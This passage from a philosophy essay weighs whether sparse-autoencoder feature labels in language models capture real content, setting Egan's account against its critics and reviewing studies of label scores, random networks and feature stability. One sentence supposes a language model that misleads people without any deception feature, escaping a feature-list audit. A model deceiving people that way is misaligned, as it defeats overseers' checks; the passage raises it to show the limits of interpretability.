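- It could use a single algebra feature with direction m + a, active at strength 1. This direction has length √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ.

The reconstruction is equally good in both cases, so training favours the single feature. The mathematics feature is then active on geometry and calculus but not on algebra. Its label, "mathematics", would still score well, because few of the random inactive passages would be about algebra.

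One of Kim and colleagues' experts found a similar gap by comparing two features. The first feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and the second only on "state". The first seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state", an exception that neither feature's label showed on its own.

### Labels that fit too many features

A label may also be too coarse to identify its feature. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 hand-labelled features from Gemma 2 2B and the small model Pythia 70M. The experts who labelled them used only 235 different labels, and 82 percent of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", was used for 101 features.

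McCann measures how much a label narrows down the choice of feature. If N features have labels and nₐ of them share label a, the average uncertainty that remains after reading a feature's label is:

Σₐ (nₐ/N) log₂ nₐ

Suppose there are eight features, four of which are labelled "plural nouns" while the other four each have a different label. Identifying one feature out of eight takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. Knowing the feature's label leaves (4/8) × log₂ 4 = 1 bit of uncertainty on average, so the labels supply 2 bits. For the 722 features, the labels supplied 6.65 of the 9.50 bits needed. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven features.

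Detection scores can't reveal this problem, because "plural nouns" could be an accurate label for all 101 features and score well on each. In their notes, the experts describe various "plural nouns" features as active in algebra, in scientific contexts or in several languages, details that the short labels leave out. But some of the overlap is harmless, because many of the features are in different layers or models, and a researcher who already knows a feature's number doesn't need the label to identify it.

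The overlap matters more when someone has to choose a feature by its label. Ronge and colleagues found five coffee features in a single layer of Llama 3.1, with labels such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". For each feature, they picked ten terms that suited its label better than the others. On three of the five lists, a different feature was more active than the intended one. On the list for the drinks feature, which included "Pinot Noir" and "Cold brew", that feature scored 0.48, while a feature labelled "references to coffee and coffee-related experiences" scored 3.38.

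The drinks feature turned out to depend on the surrounding words. It was active after "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" by itself.

### Labels that leave out the effects

A label based on the passages that activate a feature may reveal little about the feature's effects, so Liu and Deng also tested whether its weights predict those effects better. In Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they picked features whose decoder directions promoted a coherent group of output words. They set each feature to zero on the prompt that activated it most and measured the change in the model's score for the word the feature promoted most. They did the same with a comparison feature that was active at the same place but didn't promote a coherent group of words.

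The chosen feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, against 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. So when a feature has a list of favoured words, that list is a good output label for it. But on average only about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma models met the standard for a coherent group, and this figure depends on the researchers' thresholds.

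Some features affect attention, the mechanism by which a language model moves information between words. Attention determines how much each position in the text draws on earlier positions. Liu and Deng identified features whose weights suggested that they would direct attention in the next layer. Some of these affect which earlier positions a given position draws on. Removing one of them changed the relevant attention far more than removing a comparison feature did, with median ratios from 43 to 2,161. A topic label such as "coffee" would not describe this role, even if the feature were active only on coffee.

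There is also a mathematical reason why activations alone can't establish what a feature does. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of it in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* For example, suppose every recorded activation vector has the form (x, 0) and the output always equals x. The network might be computing x or x + 5y, since y has always been zero. Steering along the direction (1, 1) would raise the output by 1 in the first case and by 6 in the second, and the recorded activations and outputs can't show which will happen.

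Guo, Li and Chen use the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" to illustrate the practical problem. A statistical method ranked Gemma 2 9B's features by how closely their activations were associated with the model's answers. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but removing the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example afterwards, but their wider results show the same problem. Across four model-SAE pairs, predictions based on association got the direction of a feature's effect right in only 17 to 35 percent of the cases where there was an effect. Predictions based on the network's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes inside it, were right in 91 to 97 percent.

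A label written from activating passages is incomplete, and more passages may not fix this. Researchers can still learn more about the feature by computing the gradients or changing the feature.

### Good labels for untrained networks

In the cases so far, the label was worse than its score indicated. Even a perfectly accurate label may not show that the network has learned anything.

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. The random models can't produce sensible text. They then had Llama 3.1 70B write and score labels for 100 features from each SAE. In many settings, the labels for the random models scored about as well as those for the trained ones. The two sets of scores overlapped across the layers of the largest model, while the gap was wider in the smallest models.

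In a control test, a trained model received a new random vector for each occurrence of a word. Label scores fell to about chance, so the procedure doesn't give everything a high score.

Even in a random network, the word "bank" starts out as the same vector each time, and the random weights transform it in a consistent way. An SAE can therefore find a feature that is active on "bank", and the label "the word 'bank'" will be true. Heap and colleagues found that features of the random networks tended to be active on only one or a few words. In the trained networks, features in later layers were active on a wider range of words, which fits the idea that they are more abstract. The average score didn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models.

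Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the language model. In one version, they kept each feature's decoder direction close to a random starting point. Its feature labels scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE. I think this comparison is less damaging than it first looks, because a label describes when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder, and they trained the encoder as usual. Their other version is more telling, because they fixed the encoder weights at random values and trained only the thresholds and the decoder. About 30 percent of the labels still scored above 0.7.

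A good score is therefore poor evidence that a feature has content in the stricter sense, since the score is the same whichever theory of content is right. A feature in a random network can carry information about the word "bank", and if carrying information is enough for content, the feature represents "bank". A teleological theorist can deny this, since no training has given the feature a function. The feature isn't a representation by Egan's standard either, because the network has no capacity that the feature could help explain.

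### Optional labels

Optional labels are harder to find in these studies than false or incomplete ones. Kim and colleagues note that different models often produce contradictory labels for the same feature, but a contradiction may only mean that one of the labels is wrong. *SAGE* (2025) criticises writing a single label in one pass, because it can miss a feature that responds to several distinct patterns. A feature that is active on both recipes and chemistry needs a label that mentions both, so "recipes" and "chemistry" are each incomplete rather than optional.

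A label is optional only if a rival label predicts the same activations and effects but sets different conditions for accuracy. The well-behaved coffee feature in Llama 3.1 may be an example. Its label is "mentions of coffee and related terms", but it could also have been "coffee". Suppose a witness falsely testifies that there was coffee in a cup. Given either label, a reader would expect the feature to be active on the testimony, and would expect more coffee in the output if someone steered the feature upwards. But the feature is accurate if its content is that the text mentions coffee, and inaccurate if its content is that there is coffee in the cup.

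Testing more passages wouldn't help us choose between the two labels, since both lead to the same predictions about each passage. We would expect such cases on Egan's view. As with the bridge and mentions of the bridge, the choice would depend on what somebody wants to explain.

A realist can reply that facts about training might favour one of the contents even though activations and steering don't, or, with Bergman, that the state may have both contents. A researcher who writes "coffee" as a label has probably never thought about false testimony, so the label may be too vague to have definite accuracy conditions. That would favour reading the label as a report of a correlation.

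None of these studies counts how many labels are optional. To count them, researchers would have to write several labels for each feature, discard any that failed on new text or under steering, and check whether the rest had different accuracy conditions. Kim and colleagues came closest, since they had three labels for every feature and three scores for every label. But they treated agreement between the labels as a sign of reliability, so two good labels with different meanings would have made each other look less reliable.

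## Whether functions and features can be identified without content

On Egan's view, a mechanism computes its function and has its vehicles whether or not anybody interprets them, and cognitive content is a gloss added later. A label can be a gloss in this sense only if the function and vehicles can be identified without content. Several philosophers doubt that they can. If a theorist has to know what a mechanism's states are about before she can say which function it computes, or which of its physical states are vehicles, then content is part of the theory itself.

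### Shagrir's gate

Oron Shagrir, a philosopher of computation, uses a simple electronic device he calls S to argue this about functions. S has two inputs and one output, each at either a high voltage (5 to 10 volts) or a low one (under 5). The output is low if both inputs are low, and high otherwise.

Voltages aren't truth values, so to describe S as a logic gate, someone has to pair each voltage with "true" or "false". There are two ways to do it:

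| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high is true | If low is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |
| high, low | high | true, false → true | false, true → false |
| low, high | high | false, true → true | true, false → false |
| low, low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |

If high counts as true, S computes OR, because the output is true whenever at least one input is. If low counts as true, S computes AND, because the output is true only when both inputs are.

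Shagrir then connects S to an arm with pressure sensors on the left and right of its grasping surface. Suppose pressure on a sensor sends S a high voltage, and a high output moves the arm. The arm will move if something presses either sensor, and we can explain this by saying that S computes OR. Now suppose an engineer rewires the arm, without changing anything inside S, so that pressure sends a low voltage and a low output moves the arm. The arm will now move only if something presses both sensors, and we can explain this by saying that S computes AND.

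Shagrir infers that something outside S determines which function it computes, and he thinks the obvious candidate is cognitive content, which he calls "specific content". In the original wiring, high voltage represents pressure on one side of the arm, so S computes OR. After the rewiring, low voltage represents pressure, so S computes AND. If he is right and cognitive content is only a gloss, the function is partly a gloss too.

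Shagrir also considers ways to avoid this conclusion. Some philosophers leave truth values out of the theory and identify S by its voltages alone. Shagrir thinks this would undermine Egan's approach, since a theory that doesn't distinguish OR from AND doesn't need mathematical content. Others identify S's function by what causes its inputs and what its output causes. He objects that the same ambiguity can arise for the sensors, gate and arm taken together, a problem that has led some of these philosophers to add facts about the wider environment. Still others hold that the function depends on the theorist's explanatory perspective, but he suspects that Egan would find this insufficiently realist.

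In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the deciding facts are causal. The two arms differ in how voltages affect behaviour, and describing that difference doesn't require mentioning representation. The causal facts may support a gloss about pressure, but she denies that the gloss explains the movement or fixes the function.

She seems right that the arm's movement can be explained without assigning a meaning to anything. In the original wiring, pressure produces a high voltage, one high input is enough for a high output, and a high output moves the arm.

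Her further claim that S's computational description is fully determinate once we have specified how S behaves at different voltages is harder to accept. The voltages in the table are the same for both arms. Adding the wiring helps but still leaves a choice. The original arm moves if something presses the left sensor or the right one, or equivalently, it stays still if nothing presses the left sensor and nothing presses the right one. Someone explaining why the arm moves will naturally treat S as an OR gate, but someone explaining why it stays still could just as correctly treat S as an AND gate.

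So Shagrir goes too far in saying that only OR explains the original arm, and the causal facts don't determine a single function as clearly as Egan suggests. Egan can still be a realist about the voltage pattern and the wiring. But "OR" then looks like one of two descriptions of that pattern, and a theorist would choose between them based on what needs explaining. Egan comes close to accepting this in her précis, where she writes that treating a mechanism's states as standing for mathematical objects has "a pragmatic rationale, as does all content attribution".

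### Grouping the voltages

Shagrir thinks theorists can also choose how to group physical states into vehicles. Suppose a device has low, middle and high voltage ranges. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle in every other case. The device computes AND if we group low and middle as 0 and treat high as 1, but it computes OR if we treat low as 0 and group middle and high as 1.

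Egan has a better answer in her adder example, where voltages fell into ranges because differences within a range did not affect what the machine did next. By that standard, this device has three vehicles, since changing an input from middle to high can change the output. If the device is part of a larger machine whose later parts respond only to high outputs, the difference between a low output and a middle one has no further effect, so there is a causal reason to group them. Either way, the theorist can find the grouping by experiment.

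Without such a standard, the grouping could be too loose. Marco Facchin, in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, points out that if a theorist may group all of an object's states into one state, x, then every object computes the function that takes x to x, and even a stone is a computer. He complains that Egan doesn't explain how to identify the right vehicles. Her requirement that vehicles have a causal role in some capacity excludes the stone, but it may leave more than one grouping.

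### Presidents and truth values

Facchin's main argument against Egan applies her reasoning about the frog to mathematical content. He thinks mathematical content is just as indeterminate as cognitive content, which would be a worse problem for Egan because she includes mathematical content in the theory proper.

He imagines an adder whose inputs stand for the numbers 1 to 9 and whose outputs stand for the numbers 2 to 18. The same machine could instead be computing a function on US presidents. Rather than adding 7 and 9 to get 16, it would map Jackson and Harrison, the seventh and ninth presidents, to Lincoln, the sixteenth.

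According to Shagrir, Egan dismisses such interpretations in her book because they explain nothing. A mathematical description is meant to characterise the causal organisation behind a capacity. This objection works well against the interpretation in terms of presidents, which only renames the numbers. Nobody could work out that Jackson and Harrison give Lincoln without adding 7 and 9.

It works less well against gates like S, where each interpretation explains something. Facchin uses a gate with the same structure and adds a device that changes either of two states into the other. This device computes NOT regardless of which state stands for "true", so its function is settled even though the content of its states isn't. If the device is attached to the gate's output, the combination still computes either NOR or NAND, depending on which state stands for "true". Adding more devices doesn't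 help, because someone can always swap "true" and "false" throughout and get another function.

Facchin also suspects that the account is circular. If a machine adds because its states represent numbers, and its states represent numbers because the machine can be interpreted as adding, then neither fact explains the other. Egan can probably avoid this by denying that either is meant to explain the other. On her account, describing a machine as an adder is the same as treating its states as numbers, and the description is justified by how well it captures the machine's causal structure. But then the numbers are no more in the machine than the edges are. Mathematical content differs from cognitive content mostly in that a mathematical description still applies when the machine's surroundings change.

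### Looking for vehicles in the brain

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, make a similar argument about vehicles. A brain contains an enormous number of signals, and nothing marks which ones matter. To find vehicles, neuroscientists look for signals that correlate with something they have chosen in advance, such as a feature of a stimulus, the start of a cue or part of an animal's behaviour. They provisionally treat the signal as representing that thing, propose a computation, and then revise everything together. They might begin by counting how often a single cell fires and end up studying the timing of its spikes, or the combined activity of a population of cells.

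Mace and Roskies conclude that content is too deeply involved in identifying vehicles for Egan to put it outside the theory. They suspect that her position will fail because either the vehicles will turn out to depend on theorists' purposes just as the contents do, or the contents will turn out to be as real as the vehicles.

Egan replies with her distinction between a state's content and the conditions the state correlates with. She also argues that a guess about content can help researchers find a vehicle without being essential to that vehicle. On her view, cells that a researcher took to represent edges would still exist if they turned out to respond just as well to shadows.

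Mace and Roskies anticipate part of this. They concede that a finished theory might describe some neural tissue in purely causal language, but they think a philosophy of neuroscience should be about what neuroscientists do, including the search. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what to call "the theory". The more serious part is about whether the search could have ended differently. If researchers who began with different contents would have divided the same tissue into different vehicles, and each division would have worked, then the choice of content would have affected the result as well as the search.

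The reader of Egan's précis who argued that intentional description comes first also argued that calling the processes that make a frog snap at a fly a "prey-catching mechanism" is already an interpretation, since they could also be described chemically or thermodynamically. Egan had told him that explanatory relevance is partly a pragmatic matter, and he thought this concession would affect her whole theory. She replied that an intentional target doesn't make the explanation intentional. This is reasonable, because a theorist's interests can direct her to one part of the frog without creating it. But the reply assumes that the frog already has parts whose boundaries don't depend on those interests.

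*Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, from another exchange about her work, raises a different objection to realism about vehicles. It argues that Egan can't be a realist about the vehicles in Marr's filter, because the filter is an idealised model that ignores noise and assumes infinite precision. This doesn't seem to follow, since astronomers can treat a planet as a perfect sphere without doubting that the planet exists. But an idealised description does leave open exactly where a vehicle begins and ends, which is the question Mace and Roskies press.

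### What researchers know about a network

Neuroscientists have to infer both the function and the vehicles from limited recordings, whereas someone with a copy of a language model can read every weight and calculate the output for any text. The software also pairs each word fragment in the input with a number, and each possible output with a word fragment. People have therefore already settled what the numbers stand for at the input and output, so a problem like that of Shagrir's gate can arise only in between.

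Some of the choices in between are harmless. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, mention two ways to change a network's weights without changing its function. One is to reorder the neurons in a layer and rearrange their connections to match. The other is to multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. If a neuron's activation is 3 and its outgoing weight is 10, it contributes 30 to the next layer. Doubling the incoming weights and bias raises the activation to 6, and halving the outgoing weight to 5 keeps the contribution at 30. The size of an activation therefore means nothing without the neuron's weights.

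Someone can know exactly which function a system computes and still be unable to explain its behavior, though. Facchin's example is the image classifier, a network that takes an image and gives a probability for each of a set of labels. Researchers build classifiers to compute such functions, so they have no hidden function to discover. Yet they were surprised to find adversarial examples, images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier confidently choose the wrong label. An image that misleads one classifier often causes the same mistake in another with different weights. Since different mathematical contents go with the same mistake, Facchin infers that the mathematics can't explain it. He thinks researchers' explanations rely on cognitive content instead.

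Much of this depends on counting a network's weights among its mathematical contents. If two networks compute nearly the same function with different weights, it isn't strange that they make the same mistakes, because the mistakes are part of the function. That still leaves unexplained why training should lead both networks to that function. Facchin discusses the proposal that classifiers rely on properties of images that are useful for choosing the right label but that a tiny change can disrupt. This could easily belong to Egan's ecological component, since it concerns correlations in the images. Facchin replies that changing the training images doesn't seem to remove the shared errors, so it is unclear which facts about the environment would explain them.

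The search for vehicles also differs in a network, because an SAE receives only activation vectors and nobody has to choose a content before finding a feature. A researcher could still start from a content, by collecting passages about the Golden Gate Bridge and looking for a direction that separates them from other passages, much as a neuroscientist looks for cells that respond to edges. If Mace and Roskies's argument were simply that vehicles can't be found without assuming a content, SAEs would be a counterexample.

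A language model's weights don't come divided into features. In *reply to matthen*, Egan listed parallel distributed processing networks, as one family of neural networks used to be called, among the computational systems with "no structures that are naturally interpretable as representations". She later allowed that a pattern of activation could be a vehicle. Which patterns in a language model are vehicles, if any, depends on whether the SAE has found a division that was already there.

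### The strong feature hypothesis

Some researchers have hoped to list every feature in a model and then check the list, for instance to make sure the model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose point out that this seems to assume there is one objective way to divide a network into features.

It is fairly well established that networks represent many things as directions. The strong feature hypothesis makes the much stronger claim that networks compute everything with such directions, and that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand without knowing what the rest of the network is doing. If this were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the network.

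Programs often use quantities that don't correspond to anything in their input or output, such as a counter that records how many times a step has been repeated. A network might well have a direction that works as a counter. The passages that activate it most would have nothing obvious in common, and nobody could understand it without understanding the procedure it belongs to. Kim and colleagues' experts found no coherent pattern for many features. Some of those features could be of this kind, although nobody has shown that they are.

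A feature's function may also vary with context. The "_6 + _9" feature helped to predict a year in one text and a minute in another. Similarly, a feature might track whether a noun is singular or plural in one kind of sentence, while the passages that activate it most strongly suggest something much narrower. A single label written for the whole network would leave out this variation.

A network may do something without having any state that represents it. A chess program that searches many moves ahead must have some state that records which move it prefers, but the reason for the preference may be spread over the whole search. Dennett described a chess program that tended to bring its queen out early, although the program contained no rule to do so. Similarly, a language model could mislead people without having a feature for deception, and then a complete list of its features wouldn't reveal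 the problem.

Even the notion of a single meaning is unclear. "Dog" looks like one concept, but so does "greyhound", and it isn't obvious whether a network that distinguishes breeds should have one direction for dogs, one for each breed, or both.

Someone can accept all this and still think the bridge feature is a real part of Claude. But the strong hypothesis would have given a realist about vehicles an easy answer, since the features would be the network's parts and the SAE would list them.

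### Small and large SAEs

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find a canonical set of features. They call a set canonical if it is unique, complete and made up of features that don't divide into smaller ones.

The test for completeness added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one trained on the same layer. If a new feature improved the reconstruction, the smaller SAE had been missing information. Reconstruction got worse when the smaller SAE already covered the same information, because it was then counted twice. The test covered eight SAEs for the small model GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

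Leask and colleagues found that they could usually predict whether adding a feature from a larger SAE would improve a smaller one by looking at the angles between feature directions. For GPT-2, a feature tended to help if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 (an angle of more than about 45 degrees). When they compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features, 657 of the larger one's features met this condition. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 3.29 on text where this feature was active, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error rose by only half as much.

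Small SAEs are incomplete, but Leask and colleagues found that many features in large SAEs are combinations of simpler ones. To explain why, they suppose that a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and would need two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE could have nine features, one for each combination, and would need only one. Training rewards having few active features, so it favours the nine combined features, even if the network itself handles colour and shape separately.

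To look for combinations in a real SAE, they trained a second SAE on the first one's directions. The first had 49,152 features for GPT-2, and the second rebuilt each one from about four of 2,304 more basic directions. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A feature for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

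Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the second SAE captured only 55 percent of the variance in the first one's directions, so the breakdown leaves out nearly half of what distinguishes them. The Einstein feature may therefore represent more than the combination of "German", "scientist" and "name begins with E".

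Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of SAE size is subjective and should depend on the task. They remain unsure whether canonical features exist, and they studied only two models and no very large SAEs. Their result is less damaging to a realist about vehicles than it may sound, because a feature composed of smaller features can still be real, just as a molecule composed of atoms is. It does rule out treating a feature's level of detail as a fact about the network. Templeton and colleagues found more San Francisco features with larger SAEs, but we can't infer from this how many such features Claude has.

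Adding features indefinitely wouldn't help either. An SAE with as many features as training examples could give each example its own feature. It would then reconstruct every example perfectly, but we would learn nothing about the network.

### The same SAE trained twice

After a researcher chooses an SAE's size, a random number generator sets its initial weights. The generator's starting number is called the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activation vectors in the same order, changing only the seed within each pair.

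An SAE's features come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that matches the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize their average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if the encoder weights and the decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 on both. The share of such features was 42 percent for SAEs with about 32,000 features trained on Pythia 160M, and 30 percent for SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B.

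Adding more runs reduced the differences slowly. With nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35 percent of the features in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

The labels of unshared features scored lower on average than those of shared features, but some scored very high. One unshared feature was active on definite articles and other common words in legal language, and its label scored 0.91. Its nearest partner in the other SAE was a feature for punctuation and short connecting words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE would not have found the legal feature or had any reason to suspect it was missing.

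The proportion of features that SAEs share depends on the type of SAE. Many newer ones use TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with ReLU and a penalty on activations, like those in Templeton and colleagues' work, shared more of their features than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that over 90 percent of features were shared, but the SAEs in those studies used ReLU and had fewer features. Larger SAEs shared a smaller proportion of their features, and longer training increased that proportion.

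Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. *PhysSAE* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that solve equations from physics, and treats an average similarity of about 0.35 between seeds as a sign of different but equally valid decompositions. The survey by Barez and colleagues reports that often fewer than half of an SAE's features recur with a new seed, and recommends that researchers publish this fraction with the reconstruction error.

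The best evidence on which features recur comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and checked how many of the other 95 SAEs had a close match for each feature's direction. About 52 percent of features recurred in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, and about 10 percent recurred in 5 percent or fewer. This is more recurrence than Paulo and Belrose found, partly because the model was different and partly because only the decoder directions had to match.

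The stable features also contributed more to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable features are active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to make the comparison fair, but removing the stable ones still did far more damage to both. The unstable features were more often about spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 percent for the stable features.

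Gerasimov and colleagues then repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. As in Heap and colleagues' study, features of the random network could get good labels, but very few were stable. So the stability of features in the trained GPT-2 can't come from the SAE's training method alone. It depends on something GPT-2 acquired in training.

### What depends on the researcher

In one sense, a feature clearly doesn't depend on the researcher's choices, even though its label does. For any direction in a network's activations, even one chosen at random, there is a fact about how active it is on a given passage and about what happens when somebody steers it. The researcher's choices affect which of the infinitely many directions are listed as features.

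Researchers don't choose a random seed to suit what they want to explain, however. If a feature appears with one seed and not with another, its place on the list is arbitrary, but this is a different complaint from Egan's, which is that content depends on explanatory interests. The size of an SAE is closer to her concern, since Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose it with a task in mind. Someone studying how a model answers questions about Einstein may want an Einstein feature, while someone studying how it associates people with countries may do better with "scientist" and "Germany" features.

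The unstable features may also have a less discouraging explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues found that although these features differed from one SAE to the next, together they occupied much the same region of the activation space. Suppose that part of this region is a plane containing the activation vector (3, 4). An SAE with feature directions along the two axes would represent the vector with strengths of 3 and 4. If the directions were turned by 45 degrees, the strengths would be about 4.95 and 0.71. Both pairs of features reconstruct the vector perfectly. The second pair has a lower total strength, so it incurs a smaller training penalty for this vector, but the first pair incurs a smaller penalty for some other vectors. If the vectors are spread evenly around the plane, neither pair is better on average, and which one the SAE learns depends on the seed.

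Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether SAEs could learn unstable features when the underlying features share a plane. They created 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane, and trained SAEs on combinations of them. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the directions they found for the 20 had only about a one-in-four chance of recurring with a different seed. A shared plane is therefore enough to produce unstable features, though it may not account for all the unstable features in real models.

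Where SAEs trained with different seeds find different directions in the same plane, the vehicle is the plane, and a feature is only a coordinate in it. Asking which direction the network really uses would be like asking whether a town is really north of the capital or really at a certain grid reference, when both describe the same place. This is largely compatible with Egan's realism about vehicles, since the plane existed before anyone trained an SAE. It is a bigger problem for feature labels, because a label attached to one of these directions would name part of a description that would have been different with another seed.

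Recurring with every seed isn't enough to make a feature a vehicle either. Gerasimov and colleagues' main SAEs all had the same size and training rule, and a rule that favours a single "blue square" feature over separate features for "blue" and "square" will do so every time. A further test, suggested by Egan's adder, is whether later parts of the network respond to the direction as a unit. To apply it to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, researchers could train several SAEs of different sizes and with different seeds on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, look for directions that recur, and measure whether small changes along those directions affect later layers more consistently than changes along neighbouring directions. They could do this with the features numbered and the text hidden.

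## Whether content explains a network's success

Suppose researchers identified every direction that Claude uses and knew exactly how each one affects the output. They could then explain why Claude answers "Sacramento" when asked for the capital of California. To explain why the answer is right, they would need facts about California as well as Claude. A content realist thinks they would also have to say that some of Claude's features represent California. Egan thinks the facts about the network and its surroundings are enough.

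### What Egan claims

According to Egan, the theory proper is "strictly speaking, sufficient to explain the system's success (and occasional failure)" at a cognitive task. For example, the explanation of reaching combines vector subtraction with the fact that the inputs normally vary with the positions of the hand and the object. It mentions the object but not what any state is about. The standard of success comes from reaching, the capacity that the theorist set out to explain.

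One could explain Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to the question about Dallas in the same way, though Egan doesn't discuss it. The features' effects on one another produce "Austin", and such answers are usually right because the people who named a state's capital in the training text usually named the right one.

A sufficient explanation doesn't rule out other good ones. An infection explains a fever even if a complete account of the patient's molecules would explain it too. So Egan also needs the claim that content adds nothing to the rest of the theory, and most of her critics attack that claim.

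Michael Rescorla points to Bayesian models of perception, which treat seeing as a kind of statistical inference. He argues that these models identify a perceptual state as an estimate of a particular shape in the world, so its content is part of the theory. Egan replies that theorists haven't yet specified which internal structures carry out the inference. Until they do, they have to describe the states by their supposed contents, and nobody can tell whether the finished theory would need those contents. That reply wouldn't work for a language model, because researchers can inspect its structures.

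### Ramsey's conditions

William Ramsey's 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered* sets conditions for a theory of mental representation. Egan lists five:

1. Mental representations should do a job like that of familiar representations, such as sentences and maps.
2. Their content should be causally relevant to what they do.
3. The theory shouldn't imply that lots of obviously non-representational things are representations.
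4. It shouldn't presuppose abilities such as understanding.
5. It shouldn't explain representation away.

Egan thinks her account succeeds on three points. Once a theorist has assigned a content to a vehicle, the vehicle stands in for something in the same loose sense as a map does. The account doesn't count steam-engine governors as representations, because it covers only representations in theories of cognition. It also doesn't presuppose understanding, since the mechanism responds only to the vehicles' physical properties.

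Egan rejects the demand that content be causally relevant. Content is abstract, so it can't literally cause anything. The demand could at most mean that a state's content explains the role the state plays, and she thinks this "puts the cart before the horse". Theorists choose a content because it makes the state's role easy to see. Realists can answer that content matters earlier, when selection or training connects the state to behaviour.

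The demand not to explain representation away is harder for Egan to meet. Ramsey worries about theories in which representations are "mere causal relays", states that just pass an effect along. Egan says that relays become representations when a theorist interprets them, but she expects critics to reply that representation has then disappeared. She answers that this happens in any successful reduction, and that an explanation of representation in more basic terms must eventually drop the word "representation", just as biology dropped the vital force.

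That comparison also helps Egan's opponents. Biologists gave up the vital force, but they still think that organisms are alive. If correlations, uses and selection are to content what chemistry is to life, then we can explain what content is in those terms without showing that it doesn't exist. To answer this objection, Egan has to rely on the argument that such facts don't single out one content from several candidates.

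### Cells that respond to faces

Johan Heemskerk accepts Egan's standards and tries to show that content meets them. In *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, he reconstructs her argument roughly like this:

1. Content helps to explain a capacity only if it belongs to the theory proper.
2. It belongs there only if it is both essential and naturalistic. Content is essential if theorists distinguish states partly by what they represent. It is naturalistic if a natural relation determines it, and not the theorist's convenience.
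3. In fact, theorists distinguish states by the functions they compute, and convenience helps to determine content.
4. So content doesn't help to explain the capacity.

Heemskerk denies step 3 because of a 2017 study by the neuroscientists Le Chang and Doris Tsao on how macaques recognise faces. Chang and Tsao marked landmarks on images of 200 faces and summarised the differences between the faces in 50 numbers. Half describe shape, such as face width and eye height, and half describe appearance, such as skin texture. Each neuron has its own list of 50 numbers, and its response depends on the dot product of that list with the list for the face.

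If two numbers described a face instead of 50, a face might be (3, 2), where 3 describes its shape and 2 its appearance. A cell with the list (1, 0) gives 3, and a cell with the list (0, 1) gives 2. Both cells compute a dot product, but one responds to shape and the other to appearance. Location doesn't distinguish them, because both kinds occur in both brain areas that Chang and Tsao studied. Heemskerk concludes that the scientists distinguish them by content.

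Egan can reply that taking a dot product with (1, 0) and taking one with (0, 1) are different functions, since they give different results for the same face. SAE features differ from one another in the same way. Heemskerk anticipates this reply and objects that a cell's numbers are arbitrary until somebody says which aspects of a face they correspond to. But that correspondence is a correlation, and Egan already includes correlations in the theory.

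Heemskerk's better argument is about which correlations matter. Faces usually come with hands, so a cell that responds to faces will also correlate with hands. He limits content to what the earlier parts of the system can detect and the later parts can decode. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times a second for blue, but no later neuron can register a rate above 50. An experimenter could tell the two colours apart from the neuron's activity, but the brain couldn't. This limit on content doesn't depend on anyone's convenience. It also applies to language models, since a researcher may be able to read something from a direction that later layers ignore.

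Heemskerk also tries to show that changing the content would change the system. In the example, all faces become as flat as a mannequin's, but each starts to emit its own sound, and the shape cells come to respond to the sounds. The macaques would then either stop recognising faces or recognise them in a new way. But what triggers the cells also changes, and that could account for the whole difference. To isolate the contribution of content, we would have to change it while keeping the causes and correlations the same. On Heemskerk's account that is impossible, because encoding and decoding determine content.

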